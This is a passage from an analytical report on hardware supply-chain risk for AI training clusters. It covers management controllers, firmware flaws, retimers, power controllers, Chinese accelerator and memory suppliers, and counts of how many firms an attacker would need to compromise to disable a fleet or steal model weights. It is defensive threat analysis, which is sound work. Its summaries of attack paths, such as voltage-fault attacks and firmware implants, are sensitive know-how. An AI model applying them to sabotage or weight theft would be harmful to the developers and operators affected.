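Cloud companies can also limit what a BMC may do. Amazon says its Nitro servers have a security chip between the BMC and the main processor that can block traffic between them. Google uses its own Titan chip to check startup firmware. Both measures mean a developer doesn't have to trust the BMC's maker as much, but has to rely more on the cloud company.

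The number of controllers is also growing. The switch trays in NVIDIA's GB200 racks have their own BMC, and Nuvoton puts the count at 120 in a single rack (Liu, *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120*). If one company supplies all 120, a developer still has to trust only one more chip designer.

### One firmware supplier behind many server brands

The firmware on a BMC often comes from a different company than the chip. The American firm AMI, one of the largest suppliers, sells a firmware package called MegaRAC. The firmware security company Eclypsium (2022) named 17 companies known to have used MegaRAC, including Nvidia, AMD, Lenovo and Quanta.

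Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* later reported a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that could let an attacker take control of a BMC without a valid login. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in firmware for HPE and Asus servers, found it in the code of an ASRock Rack device, and estimated that it affected more than a dozen manufacturers. A customer who had bought servers from several of those brands would still have depended on AMI.

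The fix had to pass through the same chain, from AMI to the server makers, which then had to build their own updates. HPE released one on 20 March 2025 and Lenovo on 17 April, according to Network World. Dell said the flaw did not affect its servers, because it writes its own BMC firmware. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had already used. Eclypsium believes it was the first BMC flaw on that list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for action.

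This was a programming mistake, and an attacker still had to reach each controller over a network or from its server. The mistake is good evidence that one firmware supplier can affect many brands, but not that anyone has planted malicious code at AMI. An intruder at AMI could add a timer to an official release and would then need no connection to the servers. {AMI} would be a minimal cut set for shutting down a fleet that used its firmware throughout, even if the BMC chips came from both ASPEED and Nuvoton.

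How much this matters for current AI clusters is less clear. AMI's firmware ran on Nvidia's earlier DGX servers, where it accounted for all nine flaws described in SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors*. But Moore says that Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and large cloud companies are adopting OpenBMC, a free package. Anyone can inspect its code for malicious changes, which outsiders can't easily do with AMI's. Wider use of OpenBMC would put more of the industry's servers on shared code, although each company adapts it.

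Separately written firmware gives less protection than it seems to, because separate teams can make similar mistakes, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Moore found that three vendors' code omitted the same security check on incoming commands. In all, he reported 123 confirmed flaws in the management products of 31 vendors. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA researchers reported finding 18 flaws in BMC firmware used in data centres and building nine working attacks.

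Researchers also reported a case of malicious BMC firmware in 2021. An implant called iLOBleed in HPE controllers could wipe the servers' disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the implant falsely reported success and stayed in place. No comparable case of a trojan in a BMC's silicon is public, so an attacker who wants to misuse BMCs will probably try the firmware before the chip.

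### Retimers and PCIe switches

PCIe signals fade within a short distance on a circuit board, so many servers need retimers. A retimer works out which bits the sender transmitted and sends them again with fresh timing, because a simple amplifier would also strengthen the noise. SemiAnalysis notes that retimers also collect data on signal quality.

A PCIe switch forwards packets between chips, much as a network switch does between machines. It can let an accelerator exchange data directly with a network card or a disk.

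A trojan in either chip could cut a connection at a chosen time, or change numbers passing through it to an accelerator without failing PCIe's ordinary error checks. To steal weights, the trojan would have to be on a path that carries them and put them into packets that leave the building. A retimer in front of a network card is in the right position, but creating valid packets would take far more circuitry than a retimer needs to regenerate a signal.

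Astera Labs, Broadcom and Microchip, all American, are among the main sellers of both retimers and PCIe switches. Marvell and Shanghai-based Montage also sell retimers. IAPS recommends that governments identify the data centre components that come from China and move their production elsewhere. Doing so might shrink Montage's market in the West and leave fewer sellers there.

Buyers may already have few choices for PCIe 6 retimers, the newest generation. Astera's management said in February 2026 that its retimer was the only one of its type shipping in high volume, according to MarketBeat. This is a company's claim about its own product, and PCIe 6 retimers are only part of the market. Astera has used TSMC to make its retimers, so choosing Astera does not avoid that foundry. Astera Labs (2025) told investors that a limited number of end customers drive its revenue. This would help an attacker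 targeting one of those customers, because a larger share of the altered chips would reach the intended fleet and fewer outsiders would have a chance to find the trojan.

PCIe has an optional protection called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts packets and adds an authentication code. A retimer has no key, so it would handle only encrypted data and couldn't change a packet without detection. Protection against a malicious switch depends on the mode. Link mode, like MACsec, leaves the data readable inside the switch, so operators must still trust its maker. Selective mode encrypts data end to end, so the switch can read little more than the address. Neither mode stops a malicious chip from cutting the connection.

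Nvidia's Hopper GPUs lack IDE, the hardware encryption for PCIe links, so in confidential-computing mode software encrypts the data before it crosses PCIe. Blackwell GPUs added IDE, but a developer that owns its data centres may see little reason to turn it on. No large AI developer appears to have said publicly whether its training clusters encrypt PCIe traffic.

### Power controllers

A power controller compares a processor's voltage with a target and adjusts the circuits that supply it. No model data passes through the controller. Its measurements of electrical current could show how hard a processor is working, but they contain far too little information to reconstruct a model. The realistic dangers are that a compromised controller cuts the voltage and stops the processor, raises the voltage and destroys it, or lowers the voltage just enough to cause errors.

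In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) produced all three effects on ordinary servers. They assumed an attacker with full control of a server's software but no physical access. On a Supermicro board, they used flaws in the BMC to send commands to the voltage regulator and lowered the voltage until an Intel processor multiplied incorrectly.

They then tried to extract a secret key from SGX, a protected area of the processor that even the server's administrator isn't supposed to read. In 253 automated tests over about nine hours, 194 produced errors, and 66 of those revealed the key. Power chips are generally no use for theft, but this attack worked because a single faulty digital signature of the type they tested can reveal the key that made it. A wrong result in a model's arithmetic doesn't reveal the weights in the same way.

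The researchers destroyed the processor within seconds by raising its voltage to 2.84 volts, above its maximum of 1.52. They repeated this on a second processor and then stopped, partly because of the cost. On a board from ASRock they couldn't set the voltage precisely, but they could turn the regulator off, and the server stayed down until someone cut its power by hand.

The experiments used uncompromised regulators that obeyed commands from the management system, so the results are stronger evidence about BMCs than about power-chip makers. They also show what a compromised regulator could do to a processor without involving the BMC, though Chen and Oswald didn't test GPUs. They recommend regulators with a fixed upper voltage limit, which would protect against a compromised BMC but not against a dishonest regulator maker. They also found that Supermicro's next generation of boards already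 blocked the attack, with signed firmware and a filter on commands to the regulator.

Changing the voltage affects a whole region of the chip at once, so it is too crude to give a model a chosen behaviour. Permanent damage would probably be the worst outcome for a developer, since new accelerators take months to make.

Monolithic Power Systems (MPS), Infineon and Renesas are among the main sellers of these controllers. StorageReview lists all three among 14 chip companies that Nvidia named as partners for its rack designs, but the list doesn't show which company supplies which rack. Power chips use older manufacturing processes than GPUs, and Infineon and Renesas have their own plants, so a fleet could plausibly avoid TSMC for these chips. If Nvidia buys the same controller from two makers, an attacker would have to compromise both to shut down every GPU, but compromising either one could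 be enough to spoil a training run that spans the fleet.

### Nvidia, Google and Amazon servers

The suppliers of these parts are much better documented for Nvidia's racks than for servers with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. In the table, "not public" means no teardown or company document appears to name the supplier.

| Part | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
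| BMC | ASPEED in the reference design, buyer's choice in large clouds | Not public | Not public |
| PCIe switch | Nvidia, inside the ConnectX-9 | Not public | Probably Astera in some servers |
| PCIe retimer | Apparently little used on the boards | Not public | Probably Astera in some servers |
| Accelerator's power controller | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Nvidia has removed most of the need for outside PCIe switches by building a 48-lane switch into the ConnectX-9. Chu and colleagues say that PCIe signals in the rack travel about 500 millimetres across circuit boards, and that Nvidia uses better board materials to keep them readable. This leaves fewer suppliers to trust, but an intruder at Nvidia gains control of another part of the data path.

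The Trainium entries are inferred from a supply deal. StatementDog's *Astera Labs Inc (ALAB) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* describes a $6.5 billion agreement between Astera and Amazon that covers switches, signal-conditioning chips and optical parts. A switch on the PCIe connections between Trainium3 chips would carry partial results during training, so Astera would have to be trusted about as much as Nvidia is for its NVLink switch.

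### Inspecting and replacing cheap chips

These chips may matter less than accelerators if a developer can check and replace them more easily. They are easier to check in some respects. ASPEED's AST2600 is made on a 28 nm process, the newest that Puschner and colleagues tested. If its die measured 50 square millimetres, one microscope working at their speed would need about 1,900 hours to photograph it, and ten could finish in eight days. A reticle-sized GPU die would take one microscope 32,000 hours. But look-alike cells would remain a problem, and the developer would need ASPEED's layout file. A cloud company that helps design its own BMC is more likely to have the layout file for that chip.

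Firmware is easier to check than silicon, provided the check doesn't rely on the BMC's own report, which iLOBleed showed can be false. A separate chip has to do the check, or someone has to read the firmware storage directly. Chen and Oswald point out that malware scanners on the server usually don't examine this storage, and that someone could alter the firmware while the server is in transit.

How hard a chip is to replace depends on where it is. Suppose a developer had 5,000 Vera Rubin racks and wanted to replace the management module in each of its 90,000 compute trays. At ten minutes per module, 100 technicians could finish in about 19 working days, if the developer had enough modules from a supplier it trusted. But the GPUs' power controllers are on the same boards as the GPUs and host processors, and Nvidia doesn't let customers redesign those boards. To replace the controllers, the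 developer would have to replace each of the 180,000 boards or send it to a workshop.

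## Suppliers of Chinese AI clusters

US export controls stop many of the suppliers described so far from selling their best products to Chinese AI developers. Those developers use both Chinese accelerators and Nvidia chips. They buy the Nvidia chips legally, get them from smugglers or rent them in other countries. Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs most of the Chinese accelerators and sells them under the name Ascend.

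### Domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from each source through roughly the end of 2025. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
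| Chinese accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, gave almost the same total, which supports the total but not the split. The rented share is the least certain, because the big American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. Smuggling is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

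By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's chips provided about a quarter of the total, and chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, provided less than 2%. If nearly all the smuggled and rented chips were Nvidia's, Nvidia's chips provided about two-thirds.

Purchases have since moved towards Chinese chips. The research firm IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia had 34% of them, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5% and Baidu's Kunlunxin 4%. These are shares of chips, not computing power, and IDC didn't say whether they include smuggled ones. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Nvidia was still ahead in IDC's count for the first half of the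 year, though sales may have changed since.

Nvidia still dominates frontier training, even though Chinese chips have passed half the market (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, July 2026). When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, but it has kept working with Huawei's chips and recently released software to make them easier for other developers to use.

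Renting gives Chinese developers access to chips that Nvidia can't sell them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, and that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department introduced on 16 November 2026. The rule requires suppliers to have a licence for any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The US government may therefore be able to shut a Chinese developer out of a rented cluster without tampering with its chips.

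### Compute dies from TSMC and SMIC

According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by obtaining roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through the company Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Many of the dies reportedly went into the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025. A teardown of a 910C found compute dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Tom's Hardware instead describes the 910C as made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. Both accounts can be right if Huawei used dies from both foundries, but there appears to be no public count of how many came from each.

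Chinese developers therefore had to trust TSMC for most of the computing power they were using at the end of 2025. TSMC made the dies in nearly all their Nvidia chips and in many of their Huawei Ascend chips. Huawei's design reached TSMC in an order placed by another customer, so anyone there who wanted to sabotage Huawei would first have had to recognise the design. But the indirect order also meant that Huawei could hardly have complained to TSMC if it had found a suspicious flaw in the chips.

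The Ascend 950, Huawei's accelerator for 2026, depends much more on SMIC. Each of its two compute dies measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's N3P.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The table combines its estimates with Huawei's published plans.

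| Accelerator | Production | Compute dies | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 and 2026 | TSMC and SMIC | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | From early 2026 | Mainly SMIC | Huawei's HiBL 1.0, probably made by CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | From late 2026 | Mainly SMIC | Huawei's HiZQ 2.0, maker not named | 320,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stock of foreign dies and memory to run out during 2026. SMIC would then make nearly all the compute dies in new Ascend chips, and compromising SMIC alone would be enough to disable those chips, as compromising TSMC alone is for Nvidia's GPUs.

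### Memory stockpiles and CXMT

In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks. Most were an older generation made by Samsung, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Its estimate of later smuggling is much less reliable because it is based on unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung memory.

Huawei now designs its own memory but hasn't said who makes it. The most likely maker is CXMT, China's largest DRAM company. Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) calls it HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a slower type common in phones, because its bandwidth is low and, in a purported photograph, it sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. LPDDR has no base die, so if Epoch AI is right, an attacker would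 have one fewer place to put a trojan.

The 950DT needs fast stacked memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can supply enough for 240,000 of these accelerators in 2026, or about 960,000 working stacks at four per accelerator. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3, but only 20% to 30% of its newer HBM3E reportedly works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Nobody has confirmed any production at XMC. The number of 950DTs could therefore be much lower, or more of them could contain smuggled memory.

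Huawei also plans to present a new HBM design at a chip conference in 2027. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) explains that the design bonds a control die directly to a stack of five wafers. Like the base die in ordinary HBM, the control die would probably handle all the stack's data. Huawei hasn't named the control die's manufacturer. If SMIC made both the control die and the compute dies, an attacker who compromised SMIC could alter the same data in either die.

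CXMT also makes the ordinary DRAM that host processors use. Its share of world DRAM revenue was 9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to ITHome, but its memory could be in close to 100% of a fleet of new Ascends.

### Packaging and Huawei's network

China has several large packaging firms, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Huawei doesn't appear to have said which of them assembles its accelerators, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them any one packager handles. Tongfu has worked with CXMT on HBM samples, and CXMT is building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. CXMT could then make the DRAM dies, stack them and test the stacks itself, as Samsung already does.

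Huawei supplies the network too. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will connect up to 8,192. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs. Huawei's systems need more chips because each chip is weaker, so Huawei's switches carry traffic that, in an Nvidia cluster, would leave the rack and enter a separate network.

These connections use a Huawei protocol called UnifiedBus. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* describes host processors, accelerators, memory, disks, network cards and switches as equal members of the same system. This may make the system faster, but a malicious chip could reach more of the machine unless something restricts the addresses it can use. Huawei would probably design that restriction too.

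Epoch AI notes that Huawei's current systems still have a conventional Ethernet network alongside UnifiedBus. A developer could put another company's switch at the edge of the cluster to limit outgoing data, but can't use another company's switches inside a SuperPoD. Huawei doesn't appear to say which foundry makes its switch chips, though SMIC is the likely foundry for new designs.

### Foreign machines that China still needs

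SMIC can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers by exposing each one several times with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Many of those also come from ASML and need its parts and engineers. Epoch AI expects that Chinese firms won't build their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, as the US bill of April 2026 could require for some of them, SMIC's output would probably fall. As in Taiwan, dependence on ASML is much more a risk to chip supply than to chip security.

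Packaging depends on foreign machines as well. Huawei plans to stack compute dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, which requires machines that join copper contacts very precisely. The main suppliers are EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, and US export controls don't cover these machines. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese company Naura unveiled a competing machine in March 2026.

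### The 2025 restrictions on design software

In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. Synopsys stopped taking new orders there. In early July, all three companies said the department had lifted the restriction. The reversal was part of a trade deal under which China would approve exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

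Six weeks without new software probably did little lasting damage, because customers could generally keep using what they had installed. Huawei was less exposed than other Chinese designers because it had already lost normal access to American design tools after the US put it on a trade blacklist in 2019.

The episode shows that a Chinese designer that regards the US government as its main threat can't treat Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as independent. Checking the result with Cadence or Siemens software can protect a designer against an intruder at Synopsys, but one government department was able to give all three vendors the same instruction at the same time. That instruction only stopped sales and soon became public, whereas an order to tamper with the tools would have to stay secret among many engineers. There is no public evidence of such an order.

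Chinese replacements for foreign chip-design software are incomplete. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above, which doesn't cover the process used for its Ascend chips. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese vendor, is strongest in tools for analogue circuits and display panels. There appears to be no public demonstration of a large 7 nm accelerator being taken from circuit code to finished layout using only Chinese tools. Epoch AI also lists design software among the areas where China needs significant advances before Huawei can reach its goals for stacked chips.

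Cutting a chip designer off from Synopsys updates can create a security problem, because it gives the designer a reason to use unofficial copies of the software, which anyone could have altered. The developers caught by XcodeGhost had used unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's development software.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 was a weaker version of Nvidia's Hopper GPU, made for China to comply with export controls. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold it from February 2024 until the US banned it in April 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said the US would allow sales again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what the agency called back-door security risks in the H20.

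The regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion. American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to include location tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The lawmakers did make such a proposal, but it is evidence that some American politicians wanted location tracking, not that the H20 had it. The regulator published no test results, firmware or circuit images.

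Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. That is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that Nvidia hasn't. Outsiders couldn't check the denial because Nvidia didn't publish the chips' layout or the firmware's source code.

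If the H20 has the same die as the H100, as is widely believed, a trojan in the silicon would also be in chips Nvidia sold to American customers. A back door aimed only at China would more plausibly be in the firmware or the fuse settings. Chinese laboratories had plenty of H20s to examine, so the lack of any published finding is some evidence that the chip has no back door, though a government that found one might keep it secret.

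Tom's Hardware reports that data centre operators in Southeast Asia must use Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to become Nvidia cloud partners. The program shows that Nvidia can monitor where its chips are, though it isn't a back door, because Nvidia announced it openly.

Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage use of the H20, which competed with Huawei's chips. In November 2025, press reports based on unnamed sources said that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide case by case about the rest. A policy like this helps domestic chipmakers and protects against another American export ban, so it would make sense even if Beijing didn't believe in the back door.

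The government has since applied similar pressure to private buyers. The US allows some sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but Beijing is withholding approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026.

### A Chinese operator's view

Replacing Nvidia GPUs with Ascends removes several important points of trust for a Chinese developer whose main worry is the US government. The US government can put legal pressure on Nvidia and influence TSMC, but it can't order Huawei, SMIC or CXMT to alter a chip. Xu makes a similar argument about supply, saying that Chinese accelerators are less powerful but their delivery is assured.

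Foreign spies can still break into Chinese-owned suppliers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. An intruder who could do that again might find, in one company, the designs for the accelerator, its memory and its network. {Huawei} can therefore be a minimal cut set for theft as well as for a shutdown, because its chips both hold the weights and control the network through which they would leave.

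The Chinese chain also has less redundancy in memory. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising any given firm, a fleet that depends on one designer, one foundry and one memory maker has about a 14% risk of being entirely disabled. If the fleet has three memory makers and the attacker would have to compromise all of them, the risk falls to just under 10%. Nvidia's customers can come close to the second arrangement with SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, while buyers of new Ascends may depend on CXMT alone.

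A Chinese operator that bought from T-Head or Cambricon as well as Huawei would have a second accelerator designer, but the two suppliers would be less independent of each other if both used SMIC. T-Head and Cambricon already compete with Huawei for CXMT's HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that about 1 million of the accelerators supplied to China in 2026 were made overseas. It doesn't say whose they are, so some Chinese designs may still come from foreign foundries.

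### A foreign buyer's view

Few foreign buyers face this choice so far. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home, though it supplies a limited number of foreign customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei has explored.

A foreign buyer of Ascends has to trust Huawei, SMIC, a memory maker and a packager, all subject to the Chinese government's authority. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. There is no public evidence that Beijing has used the law to have an AI chip altered, or that Washington has had one altered through Nvidia. But the foreign buyer does not have the chip's layout file, and the suppliers may be unable to refuse an order or disclose it. If the Chinese government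 were the attacker, these firms could count as a single supplier.

The firms behind an Nvidia cluster are subject to several governments, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. This protects the cluster only if an attack needs firms from more than one country. Nvidia alone could be enough to disable its GPUs, in which case the American government wouldn't need Taiwan's cooperation.

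Suppose a country allied with neither China nor the United States ran half its fleet on Ascends and half on Nvidia GPUs, with the same model on both. Neither government could shut down the whole fleet through its own suppliers, but either could steal the model if it also had a way to get data out of the building.

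## Counting the points of trust behind a cluster

The number of suppliers an attacker has to subvert depends on the fleet, the intended harm and what counts as one supplier. Three imaginary fleets show how much each factor matters. One uses only Nvidia hardware, one mixes accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and one uses only Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Suppliers by layer

The all-Nvidia fleet consists of Vera Rubin racks that follow Nvidia's reference design, connected by Nvidia's Spectrum switches. The mixed fleet has equal numbers of Rubin GPUs, TPU v7s and Trainium3s and runs the same model on all of them. The Ascend fleet contains only 950PRs, so it has none of the TSMC dies or Korean memory that many older Ascends contain.

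Some details aren't public, so the count needs a few assumptions. Suppose Broadcom helped design every TPU in the mixed fleet, and Broadcom switches connect the TPUs and Trainium chips to the outside world. Suppose also that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all supply memory for each kind of non-Chinese accelerator, but that each individual accelerator contains memory from only one of them.

| Layer | All Nvidia | Mixed | All Ascend |
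|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | Nvidia; Google with Broadcom; Amazon with Alchip | Huawei |
| Compute dies | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Probably CXMT |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Not public |
| Network chip design | Nvidia | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, Amazon | Huawei |
| Network chip fabrication | TSMC | Mostly TSMC | Probably SMIC |
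| Management controller | ASPEED | ASPEED in the Nvidia racks, otherwise not public | Not public |

The cut sets below leave out outside packagers, sellers of circuit blocks, design software vendors and equipment makers, because outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet each one reaches. Including them could add cut sets but wouldn't remove any. For example, {Synopsys} would be a cut set for any fleet whose chip designers both build and check their chips with Synopsys tools.

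### Cut sets for accelerators and their network

An attacker may need to reach a single accelerator, nearly every accelerator, or nearly every accelerator and its network. Reaching the network means compromising at least one network card or packet switch through which an accelerator's data would leave. The table lists minimal cut sets with up to three members.

| Target | All Nvidia | Mixed | All Ascend |
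|---|---|---|---|
| Any accelerator | Any one of 5 firms | Any one of 9 firms | Any one of 3 firms |
| Nearly every accelerator | {Nvidia}, {TSMC}, {SK hynix, Samsung, Micron} | {TSMC}, {SK hynix, Samsung, Micron}, {Nvidia, Google or Broadcom, Amazon or Alchip} | {Huawei}, {SMIC}, {CXMT} |
| Nearly every accelerator and its network | {Nvidia}, {TSMC} | {TSMC}, {Nvidia, Broadcom, Amazon or Alchip}, {Nvidia, Google, Amazon} | {Huawei}, {SMIC} |

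For all three fleets and all three targets, compromising one firm can be enough. In a fleet that mixes accelerators, compromising Nvidia alone is no longer enough to reach nearly all of them, because an attacker there would reach only a third of the fleet, but compromising TSMC alone still can be. Mixing also raises the number of firms through which an attacker could reach at least one accelerator from five to nine.

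The Ascend fleet has the fewest suppliers, and each one's parts are in the whole fleet. If an attacker also needs to compromise the network, CXMT no longer counts as a separate point of trust. As a memory maker, it would need help from Huawei or SMIC, and either of those could carry out the whole attack alone.

### The count for each harm

An attacker has to reach nearly every accelerator to disable a fleet, but only some to spoil a training run. Reaching one is enough to steal weights, if there is a way to send them out of the cluster. For each harm, the next table counts the firms that could cause it alone.

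| Harm | All Nvidia | Mixed | All Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable nearly every accelerator | 3 (Nvidia, TSMC, ASPEED) | 1 (TSMC) | 3 (Huawei, SMIC, CXMT) |
| Spoil one training run | 5 | 5 or 6, depending on the accelerator | 3 |
| Steal weights, with a way out already | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Steal weights, without a way out | 2 (Nvidia, TSMC) | 5 (Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Broadcom, Amazon) | 2 (Huawei, SMIC) |

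ASPEED is listed only under disabling a cluster, because its controllers can cut the power but don't normally handle model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls the management layer a "blast radius multiplier", since a compromise there can spread across a cluster. A developer could take ASPEED off the list by installing its own management boards with another company's chip.

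The figures for spoiling a run assume that the accelerators authenticate their traffic, so a malicious network switch can't change numbers unnoticed, and that each run uses one kind of accelerator, as large runs normally do. Published attack research also often assumes a single malicious supplier. In the wear-out attack that Heidary and Joardar simulated, the attacker is either a foundry or a seller of circuit blocks, and the chip's designer runs the final tests without detecting the attack.

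An attacker might also want to slow a fleet down without stopping it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a Sandia National Laboratories study, lists this among the aims of attackers who target AI systems. In most large training runs, all the accelerators wait for the slowest one at every step. A single memory maker could therefore delay a whole run if its stacks occasionally paused, although operators already look for slow machines and remove them.

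The mixed fleet looks worst for theft without an existing way out, because any one of five firms could do it alone. But a developer that rents Google's and Amazon's chips has to trust both companies anyway, so Broadcom is the only real addition to the firms it must trust.

An independently made device that limits outgoing data protects against theft more than mixing accelerators does, because an attacker must then compromise at least two suppliers. The device does not stop a timer from switching the accelerators off.

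### Firms, sites, teams and governments

So far, each firm has counted as one point of trust. That makes sense if the attacker controls a company's management or its central design files, but many attackers would have less access.

How many sites an attacker would need to change Rubin's compute die depends on the stage of the attack. TSMC prepares mask data and makes masks in Tainan, so an attacker who alters the data there may need only that site. An attacker who tampers with wafers on the production line would probably have to work in several production units at Fab 18, and also in Arizona if the fleet contained Blackwell GPUs from that plant.

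Counting teams separately can raise the number of points of trust again. If one team at TSMC prepares the mask data and another independently compares it with the customer's layout, an attacker has to get past both. Without that independent check, getting past one team is enough. Outsiders don't know whether TSMC does the check.

An attacker may also need only one person, who might not work for any firm in the tables. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a rogue process engineer or someone who intercepted the design files on their way to the foundry could alter a chip.

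The count falls if the attacker is a government, because one government could pressure several suppliers. The United States could pressure Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and Amazon, so if it were the attacker, the three design firms needed to compromise the mixed fleet would count as one. Taiwan could reach nearly every accelerator in the all-Nvidia and mixed fleets through TSMC. South Korea could reach about 83% of the accelerators in either fleet through SK hynix and Samsung, if the fleet's mix of memory suppliers matched the mid-2026 market. China alone could compromise the Ascend fleet.

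A developer that buys Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips is therefore better protected against a bribed engineer at one design firm, but hardly any better against the American government. A claim that an attack needs "three suppliers" means little unless the reader knows what is being counted and who the attacker is.

### The memory layer in numbers

The supplier count varies most for memory, because three firms share the market. If a fleet's memory matched the revenue shares of mid-2026 (SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18%) and each accelerator used memory from only one firm, compromising one supplier would affect up to half the accelerators, two up to about 83%, and all three the whole fleet.

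An attack through the base die would again need only one supplier if TSMC makes every base die, as reports suggest it will for NVHBM. Mixing memory brands at random inside each package can have a similar effect, because SK hynix's memory would then be in 99.6% of Rubin GPUs and even Micron's would be in about 80%.

Market shares are also a poor guide to how many suppliers a single fleet relies on. Suppose the market consisted of two equally large buyers, and one bought only from SK hynix while the other bought from Samsung and Micron. The market shares would still be about 50%, 33% and 18%. But an attacker would need to compromise only one memory maker to reach all of the first buyer's fleet, and two to reach all of the second's, even though three companies supply the market.

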